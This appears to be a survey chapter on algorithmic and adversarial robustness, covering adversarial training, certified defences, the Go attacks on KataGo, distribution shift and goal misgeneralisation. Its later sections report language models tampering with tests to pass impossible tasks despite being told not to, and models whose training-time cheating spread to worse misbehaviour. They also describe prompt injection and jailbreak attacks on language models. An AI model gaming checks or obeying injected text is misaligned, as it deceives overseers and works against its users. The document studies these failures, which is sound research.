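Adversarial training requires a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step takes about nine times the usual computation when the search for adversarial examples runs for ten steps. Their best CIFAR-10 model also needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training images.

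It also tends to make a model less accurate when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On unaltered images, the defended models averaged 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model. Part of this gap comes from older or weaker network designs, and the average gap was 7.6 points against undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

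Adversarial training may also widen the differences in accuracy between classes, according to evidence cited in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025). The paper also cites a test of six defences, all of which made it easier to work out whether a particular example had been in the training data. If a model were trained on a hospital's patient records, this could reveal who the patients were.

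### Why many defences failed

A defence can look strong because the attacks tried against it were weak. If a search finds no harmful change, the test score is the same whether none exists or the search missed one. An adaptive evaluation reduces this doubt by using attackers who know how the defence works and design their attacks to defeat it.

Such attackers broke many published defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that most defences respond to particular attacks, while an attacker needs only one route that the defence leaves open. Researchers repeatedly blocked known attacks, and others then found new ones.

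RobustBench tries to establish which defences work by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. This makes the scores comparable, but developers could tune a defence to those four attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts adaptive evaluations, which take much longer and can't be standardised, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

Several defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fail under attack. Four published defences classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, but less than 1.4% of attacked ones. Another scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under further attacks. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a further attack lowered this to 73.10%. Bunzel, who uses only the AutoAttack scores, still counts it as the most robust model. Any such score is an upper limit on a model's robustness, since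 a better attack could lower it.

### The state of the CIFAR-10 benchmark

These are the lowest known scores on RobustBench when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
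| Best entry from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is right on about 93.7% of unaltered images and 73.7% of attacked ones. The table's newest entries date from 2024, so it may miss later progress. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench is right on 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

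Combining a defended network with an undefended one can recover some of the accuracy lost on unaltered images. One such pair scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack. The first score is higher than that of the undefended network in the table, but well below the 99.5% of the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison.

More computing power alone probably won't close the remaining gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Assuming that training methods stay the same, Bartoldson and colleagues projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

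A perfect score may not be desirable. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. If an attacked image of a horse no longer looks like a horse, a model that still answers "horse" gets credit for a doubtful answer. Their human study was small, but it suggests comparing the best model with a ceiling of about 90%, not 100%.

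### Randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that no change within a given region can alter the model's answer, which avoids the contest between attacks and defences. Randomised smoothing can provide one for any classifier, however large. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) train a base classifier on noisy images. To classify a new image, they add random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, run the base classifier on each copy and return the most common answer.

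Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the probability that the base classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A length of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to move 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels out of 255.

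With two classes, *p_B* is 1 − *p_A* and the radius becomes *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*). The proof for this case starts from the fact that moving the image by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. Of all base classifiers that give answer A on a share *p_A* of the old cloud, the one that gives it least often on the new cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. Even for that classifier, the share is still

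Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*),

where ‖*δ*‖ is the length of the change. This is above one half exactly when ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p_A*). If *σ* is 0.5 and *p_A* is 90%, the radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could lower the vote for A to 61% at worst, which still wins, while a change of length 0.7 could lower it to 45%.

Nobody can compute *p_A* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The chance that sampling error produces a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If the limit is correct, no attack within the radius can succeed, whatever the method.

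On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifiers performed as follows:

| Radius | Correct and certified at this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, but a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 noisy copies and took 0.15 seconds.

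These radii are small compared with the changes that other threat models allow. Moving every colour value in a standard ImageNet picture by 4/255, the usual limit for attacks on that dataset, produces a change of length 6.1. Adding a fake corner mark to an X-ray by turning a 10-by-10-pixel square from black to white would produce a change of length 10. None of the certificates in the table would cover either change.

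A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues point out that an already altered image can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. The program that answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray would receive a certificate for every patient. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "certified" could persuade a buyer to drop other security measures.

Other methods give certificates without sampling, and without the 0.1% risk. They limit how fast a network's output can change with its input, a rate called the Lipschitz constant. If a two-class model's score is 0.8 and the constant is at most 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can take the score past zero and alter the answer. The usual way to bound the constant is to multiply the bounds for all the layers. In a deep network this product grows as fast as Xu and Mannor's *ε* did, and the certified radius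 becomes too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the constant at 1 by design. Its networks have one to two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points over earlier models of this type.

### Go programs and purpose-trained opponents

A model that outperforms humans at a task can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes an experiment in Go, a board game in which the best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It was not a strong player in general, and human amateurs could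 beat it.

The strategy that beat KataGo also worked against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and a separate team at DeepMind beat its own copy of AlphaZero. KataGo remained vulnerable even when it had time for 10 million search steps per move, far more than it needs to outplay people.

KataGo had exploitable weaknesses even though Go should have been a favourable case for the defender. A Go program is designed to beat an opponent who is trying to beat it, and its search lets it check moves before playing them. KataGo's excellent record did not reveal these weaknesses because it came from games against opponents who were not looking for them.

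Later attempts to fix the programs had limited success. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others, mostly at FAR.AI, tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the positions that had caused trouble, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three. This is strong evidence that high average skill does not by itself make a system reliable in the worst case, although Go is only one domain. The FAR.AI essay also allows for the more hopeful reading that KataGo's defeats may reflect gaps in its ability that more capable systems would not have, since it was known to struggle with positions that need careful counting.

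### Language models

The main threat to a language model is a user who writes prompts to get content that its developer trained it to refuse, as Robey (2024) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Agents also face hostile text in the web pages, emails and files they read, which may lead them to act against their user's wishes.

Methods from image classification are hard to apply to language models. An attacker can write almost anything, so there is no natural equivalent of a small change to each pixel. Deciding whether an attack has succeeded also takes judgement, because a long answer can be harmful in part. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take both images and text, but its certificates cover only the image. According to the paper, extending them to text in a general and meaningful way would require new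 ideas and algorithms.

Adversarial training has helped language models resist attacks but has not solved the problem. The FAR.AI essay cites 2022 work in which a model remained vulnerable after extensive adversarial training. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, have since been as effective against defences for language models as they were against those for image classifiers. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others tested 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

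## How algorithmic and adversarial robustness differ and where they meet

A new scanner and a dishonest patient can both make the pneumonia classifier fail, but engineers have to test for the two failures differently.

| | Algorithmic robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Weather, patients, staff routines, new equipment | Someone who wants a wrong output |
| Usual measure | Average performance under the new conditions | Performance on the worst input the attacker can reach |
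| Response to a defence | Usually none | The attacker looks for another weakness |
| Main assumption | Engineers can sample or describe the new conditions | The attacker keeps to a stated budget and set of actions |
| Success | An acceptable loss of performance in the conditions that occur | No attack within the budget works |

How long a test result stays valid depends on how people respond to the defence. Suppose engineers crop the corners off every X-ray. Staff at the second hospital keep using their portable machine as before, so the repair keeps working, and 1,000 labelled images are enough to measure how well. A patient who wants a sick note will find that the fake mark no longer works and may instead try a faint pattern over the lungs, which the engineers never tested.

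The choice between average and worst case matters most for rare failures. If one image in a million makes the classifier fail badly, a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year should expect one such failure every 20 years, but an attacker who finds such an image can submit it every day.

The assumptions also allow different inputs. A limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value excludes images from a new hospital, which differ from the old ones by far more. A sample of images from five hospitals probably contains none that anyone altered on purpose.

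### Worst-case risk over a set of distributions

One formula covers both kinds of robustness. Let *U* be a set of distributions that a model *f* might meet in use. Its worst-case risk is

*R*(*f*, *U*) = max over *q* in *U* of E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *q*.

Distributionally robust optimisation means training a model to make this quantity as small as possible. The choice of *U* determines which problem the training addresses:

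| Distributions in *U* | Meaning of the worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| The training distribution *p*₀ alone | Ordinary expected loss |
| Those of five named hospitals | Loss at the worst of the five |
| Every mixture of adults and children | Loss on the group that the model handles worse |
| Everything within a distance *ρ* of *p*₀ | Loss under the most harmful shift of that size |
| Everything that results from moving each input by at most *ε* | Loss under attack |

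With mixtures, the worst case is always a single group. If the classifier is wrong about 4% of adults and 24% of children, its error when a share *s* of the patients are children is 4 + 20*s* percent, which is highest when all the patients are children. In the last row, the attacker can move each image separately, so the worst distribution moves every image to its own worst point. The highest possible average loss is then the average of each image's highest loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise.

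For the fourth row, one can measure the distance between two distributions as the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The worst shift of size *ρ* moves that share from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong, which raises the error by *ρ*. In the invented hospital case, the corner-mark model's error rose by the full distance between the two hospitals, so the shift was the most harmful possible for its size, even though the staff who caused it did not know about the classifier.

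Such bounds are often useless for whole images. Vepakomma warns in the lecture notes *Robustness in train and test time* that they can be close to vacuous. Photographs of dogs in a forest and of dogs on a road are very far apart by these measures, although most of the pixels that differ are unrelated to the dog. If two scanners never produce the same image, the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%.

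The "adversary" in this mathematics can be imaginary, so the mathematics also applies to distribution shift, which involves no attacker. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies worst-case risk to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The adversary chooses the most harmful distribution of tasks within a fixed distance of the one used in pretraining. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating twice the distance takes four times the capacity. The paper offers this as an explanation of why larger models often cope better with distribution shift.

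A set of test conditions that includes ordinary shifts and attacks separately doesn't cover both occurring at once. Suppose the classifier scores 80% at the second hospital and 55% on attacked images from the first. Its worst accuracy across these two conditions is 55%, but it could be lower on attacked images from the second hospital. Ordinary shifts can also compound each other. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that several shifts at once typically did more harm than one alone, with some exceptions.

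Other measures fall between the average and the worst case. Robey develops methods that aim for good performance under most changes rather than all, including one based on a quantile of the risk across domains. For the classifier that loses 1 point of accuracy at 19 hospitals and 14 at a twentieth, such a measure could be 1 point, since the loss is no higher than that at 95% of the hospitals. A supplier might reasonably accept that figure if encountering the twentieth hospital is a matter of chance, but not if someone can choose to send every image through it.

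### Random and chosen changes of the same size

A linear score shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of a change. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's *d* colour values by a weight and adds up the results, and let ‖*w*‖ be the length of the list of weights. A change of length *ε* moves the score by

*ε* · ‖*w*‖ · cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the change and the weights. The attacker makes this angle zero and moves the score by the full *ε*‖*w*‖. A random change has no preferred direction. The squared cosines of its angles with *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and the score typically moves by only *ε*‖*w*‖/√*d*.

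A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Random noise would have to be about 388 times as long as the attacker's change to move the score as far. The chance that a random change of the same length as the attacker's moves the score even a tenth as far is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a more general version of the attacker's half of this calculation. The attacker's best move depends on how the threat model measures a change:

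| Limit on the attacker | Largest movement of the score |
|---|---|
| Length of the change is at most *ε* (ℓ2) | *ε* times the length of the weights |
| No single value changes by more than *ε* (ℓ∞) | *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights |
| Absolute changes add up to at most *ε* (ℓ1) | *ε* times the largest absolute weight |

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) summarises a well-known explanation of why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs: although the networks are not linear, they behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up. The paper also notes that images made to fool one model often fool others, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data or the learning process.

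### Errors in noise and errors under attack

The same geometry connects a model's mistakes on noisy images with its weakness to attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with an image that a classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise at right angles to it matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation *σ*, so if a share *μ* of noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the original image is

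*D* = −*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*μ*).

With *σ* at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, *D* is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The length of the noise is about *σ*√*d*, so it grows with the number of colour values, while *D* stays the same. For the 224-by-224 image, the noise is about 39 long, so the nearest error is roughly 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would alter each colour value by less than a sixth of one brightness level out of 255.

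Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri", at 0.024.

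A theorem extends part of this to boundaries of any shape. If a share *μ* < ½ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. When *σ* is 0.1, the typical noisy copy can be 0.5 away from any error only if the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million. The theorem applies only to images that are already noisy, so it gives no guarantee about clean ones.

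Testing in noise can also be a quick check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. But a defence can fail this check and still work. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small attacks but was no more accurate in noise, because its decision boundary was not close to flat.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared adversarial errors with ordinary test errors by training networks on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited data. The ordinary errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attack could use only images that the task itself might produce, 90% of the adversarial errors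 disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary errors. This is compatible with the findings of Ford and colleagues, because Gaussian noise also creates images that the task would not produce. The formula from Ford and colleagues therefore links attacks to noise but not to changes such as a move to a different hospital.

### Adversarial training and image corruptions

If attacks and noise exploit the same weakness, training against attacks should help with noise. It does, but it can make other corruptions worse. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corruption. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

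| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Changed contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

At the most severe contrast setting, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

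Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad areas of light and dark and fast waves for fine detail. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast mostly affect broad areas. Noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to rely less on fine detail, which helps only when the fine detail has changed. When the researchers added noise made only of the slowest waves, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks.

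Fog is a clear exception to this explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns because natural images consist mostly of broad patterns.

AutoAugment, which trains models on a varied mix of image transformations, beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Its developers had tuned it for accuracy on unaltered images, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes before the test to avoid an unfair advantage. Training on varied transformations seems to protect against ordinary corruption better than training on one kind of worst case.

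Evidence from medical images is more favourable to adversarial training. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested it on five datasets of small images. On retinal scans, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.9% to 72.6% but raised accuracy on corrupted ones from 27.7% to 60.9%. On tissue slides, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on unaltered images and rose from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training gave the best result under corruption on every dataset except the pneumonia chest X-rays. The corruptions were all artificial, such as blur and contrast changes, so the study doesn't show how adversarial training would affect accuracy at a new hospital.

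Mouton and colleagues also showed that the patterns attackers exploit can help a network classify images correctly. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. A second network trained only on these images still classified 81.6% of the original pneumonia test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The invisible patterns predict the diagnosis much as the corner mark does at the first hospital, and a network that uses them is vulnerable to someone changing them.

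### Adversarial training and misleading cues

Adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on cues like the corner mark. Suppose a lung shadow and the mark each provide a number, +1 for pneumonia and −1 for health, and the two nearly always agree at the first hospital. One model's score is the shadow's number, and another's is the average of the two. If an attacker can make a change of length 1.2, the first model's score can move by 1.2, enough to make +1 negative. The second model's two weights of 0.5 form a vector of length 0.71, so its score moves by at most 0.85 and stays positive. The second model is safer from this attacker, but its score will often be zero at the second hospital, where the mark and the shadow often disagree.

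Moayeri and colleagues prove the general result for linear regression. Training against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on misleading cues because the attacker must split a fixed budget across the features, and using more features spreads it more thinly. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so a second cue gives no protection unless its scale is larger than the genuine cue's. In the example, an ℓ∞ attacker moves both models' scores by the same amount.

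They then examined 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On images with noise or blur, the networks' accuracy was roughly proportional to their accuracy on ordinary images. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the networks did worse than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. In another test, the researchers replaced each image's background with one from a random class. Compared with a new background from the same class, this lowered accuracy by 9.7% for an ordinary network and by 18.9% for a network trained against strong ℓ2 attacks.

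A misleading cue can improve a network's resistance to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class and varied how reliably the tint predicted the class. Networks did better under attack when the tint was more reliable, as long as the test images kept the tint.

The trade-off does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that ℓ∞ changes to the training data can reduce reliance on a misleading cue that is only moderately common. The changes can also help when the cue is very common, if the genuine feature is easier to learn. Their evidence comes from a simplified theory and artificial data.

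### Transfer in newer models

Reviews of newer models also report that adversarial training can improve or harm generalisation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites FreeLB, an adversarial training method that improves how language models generalise in most settings. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) warns that adversarial training can harm a vision-language model's performance on tasks it was not trained for, because the altered images themselves introduce a distribution shift. It also finds that research on defences takes too little account of natural variation.

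Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, studied models that several parties train together without sharing their data. He scored each party's contribution to stability under random noise and to resistance to attacks, and the two scores had correlations above 0.5. This is further evidence that noise and attacks are related, but it is not evidence that either resembles a change of population.

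*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) tests image changes that fall between tiny attacks and large natural shifts. A language model proposed additions to a caption, such as "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" for a photo of a dragonfly. An image generator drew each scene, and an object detector rejected pictures in which it couldn't find the dragonfly. The researchers then selected the picture on which a fairly weak classifier had the highest loss. They repeated this for up to three rounds, keeping the earlier additions each time.

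These pictures reduced the accuracy of stronger classifiers by about 45%, although only the weak one had been used to select them. Neither adversarial training nor training methods designed for distribution shift helped significantly. Generated pictures without the added details reduced accuracy by at most 1%, so the artificial style did not cause the drop. Some of the drop may come from incorrect labels, however. When people checked pictures that had passed the detector, about one in six did not contain the object, and selecting the pictures with the highest loss could raise that share.

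Ordinary shifts seem to have more in common with one another. Jeon and colleagues tested more than 100,000 models on combinations of new domains and misleading correlations. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others, and simple alterations of the training images gave the best overall results.

Conversely, robustness to ordinary change provides only a small benefit against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that training with random noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, but less than adversarial training did. Mouton and colleagues tested ordinary medical classifiers and found that they classified almost no attacked images correctly, regardless of their accuracy on unaltered ones.

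### Cases near the boundary

When loan applicants learn how a credit model works, their behavior can fall between ordinary change and a typical attack. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, and applicants can gain 30 points by moving debt between cards, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. Everyone who scored between 570 and 599 can now get a loan. Raising the cut-off to 630 would restore the old standard for applicants who move debt, but it would also reject applicants who scored 600 to 629 and didn't move debt.

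Loan applicants who try to raise their score from a credit model want the loan and may not care whether the model is right. Some are creditworthy people whom the model had underrated, so raising their score corrects an error. A worst-case analysis that assumes every applicant tries to maximise the model's loss would therefore be too pessimistic. Another difficulty is that paying off a debt may raise both an applicant's score and their true chance of repayment.

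Pejo describes a similar case in jointly trained models. If participants are paid for their contribution, they can sometimes earn more by splitting their data strategically. This makes the shared model worse, but as a side effect of trying to earn more money.

Spam contains both kinds of change. Some senders misspell words to get past a filter, while others write about a new product because they have started selling it. The same unfamiliar words may appear in both cases. Blocking one misspelling will probably lead the senders who used it to try another, but it won't affect what the other senders sell.

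A careless user can accidentally type the same input that an attacker might choose, though less often. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested language models on standard multiple-choice questions with small changes to the wording or typing. Typing errors and altered spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models, while paraphrases did little harm. Suppose a certain typing error makes a model fail and occurs in one of every 10,000 messages. If ordinary users send a million messages a day, they would cause about 100 failures a day. An attacker who knows about the error can include it in every message and make the model fail each time.

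Ordinary processing that nobody designed to fool a classifier can also do as much damage as an attack. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on very noisy images. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise directly, but only 10% on a public version of the same test whose creators had saved the noisy images as compressed files. In one example, the network labeled an image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, but labeled it "submarine" after compression, although people could hardly tell the two versions apart.

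### Intent, worst-case analysis or selection

Jensen and colleagues separate the two kinds of robustness by intent, excluding from algorithmic robustness changes "explicitly designed by an adversary to change system performance". The argument for using intent is that it helps to predict what happens next. A hostile person will react to a defence, and the defender can respond with passwords, prosecution or a ban, none of which works against natural causes such as fog. The EU's AI Act similarly treats attempts by unauthorised people to exploit a system as a cybersecurity matter.

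But engineers often can't tell intent from the data, and relying on intent can lead them to choose the wrong test. A saboteur who smears grease on a hospital's scanner wants the classifier to fail but may know nothing about how it works. The images look like those from any dirty scanner, so the hospital needs ordinary robustness to blur. Sivakumar and colleagues have no hostile intent, yet ordinary robustness didn't protect the classifiers from their pictures.

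Whether a requirement is worst-case or average-case tells engineers how strict it is, not where the change comes from, and they can apply either standard to ordinary or adversarial change. A regulator may demand a minimum accuracy at every hospital, which is a worst-case requirement about ordinary change. A bank may care about its average loss to fraud, which is an average-case requirement about adversarial change. Calling all worst-case requirements adversarial and all average-case requirements ordinary would misclassify both examples, although it would match much of the mathematics, and a worst-case guarantee does hold whatever causes the change.

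Selection is a better dividing line for predicting how often a system will fail. The question is whether someone or something chose the change because of its effect on the model's output. One can test this by asking whether the same change would have happened if the model had been different:

| Case | Intends the system to fail? | Selects the change for its effect on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a portable X-ray machine | No | No |
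| A patient adds a fake mark to get a sick note | Yes | Yes |
| A saboteur greases the scanner | Yes | No |
| An applicant moves debts to raise a score | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Researchers keep the hardest pictures | No | Yes |

Selecting difficult inputs can lower a model's accuracy even without an attacker. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a classifier got them wrong. The models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested scored 27% on it. They scored higher on most of the other ImageNet variants in the comparison, whose creators had not chosen images for their difficulty.

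Inputs count as selected only if the choice favours particular outputs from the model. Dependence on the model is not enough, because a model can influence its data without anyone looking for errors, as when doctors treat the patients it flags. Selection is also a matter of degree. If a model fails on 1% of inputs, a user who submits one at random has a 1% chance of causing a failure. Someone who can try 100 random inputs and keep the worst has a 63% chance, and with 500 tries the chance is above 99%. A training procedure can do the searching instead of a person. When it looks for outputs that a reward model scores highly, it can find ones that the reward model overrates.

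## Robust goals, and inputs found by optimisation

An accuracy score measures how often an agent fails, but not whether it has lost its skill or is skilfully doing the wrong thing. For example, two robots might learn to take parcels to a reception desk that stood beside the front door in every training building. In a new building, the desk is on the third floor. Both robots have a delivery rate of zero there, but one gets stuck on the furniture while the other crosses the lobby smoothly and leaves every parcel by the door.

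*AI Robustness*, a definition page on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, covers both failures by defining robustness as an agent's ability to maintain its goal and its capabilities in different environments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second robot's failure *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent still acts capably, but its behaviour fits a different reward from the one used in training. Here "goal" describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent need not have an explicit plan. Langosco and colleagues think this failure might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents.

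### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

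An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway, because it lies in the way. In a later version of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent that paid no attention to the coin still got it 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent got it about 59% of the time, only 3.6 percentage points more, perhaps because it was better at avoiding hazards. Its score is therefore almost no evidence that it had learned to go for coins.

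The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong target from the part that chooses actions.

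Another test used a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest took one key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in new levels. A maze with cheese in one corner required more variation, because the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. The researchers already knew which feature to vary in these games. The designers of the pneumonia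 classifier could have varied the corner mark, but only if they had noticed it.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were optimising some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a policy with no particular goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

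Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The cheating came from a faulty reward that reinforced it, but its spread to other behaviour is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

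*CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which four leading models had to write a sorting program. When the task was impossible, the models often tampered with the tests to pass, even if the prompt forbade it, and they often acknowledged that this was dishonest. So they could still recognise what the user wanted. But the result doesn't show how often models would cheat on a task they could pass honestly.

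### Robustness to scale

Jensen and colleagues consider only changes in a system's task or environment, but the system can also become more capable. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) argues that a design for a safe AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when this happens. He distinguishes three versions of this requirement.

*Robustness to scaling up* means that a system's safety does not depend on the system being weak. One check is to ask what would happen if the system fully maximised whatever it is optimising. For example, a designer might add restrictions so that the easiest way to reach a target also has a desirable side effect, but a more capable system may find a way around the restrictions and reach the target without the side effect.

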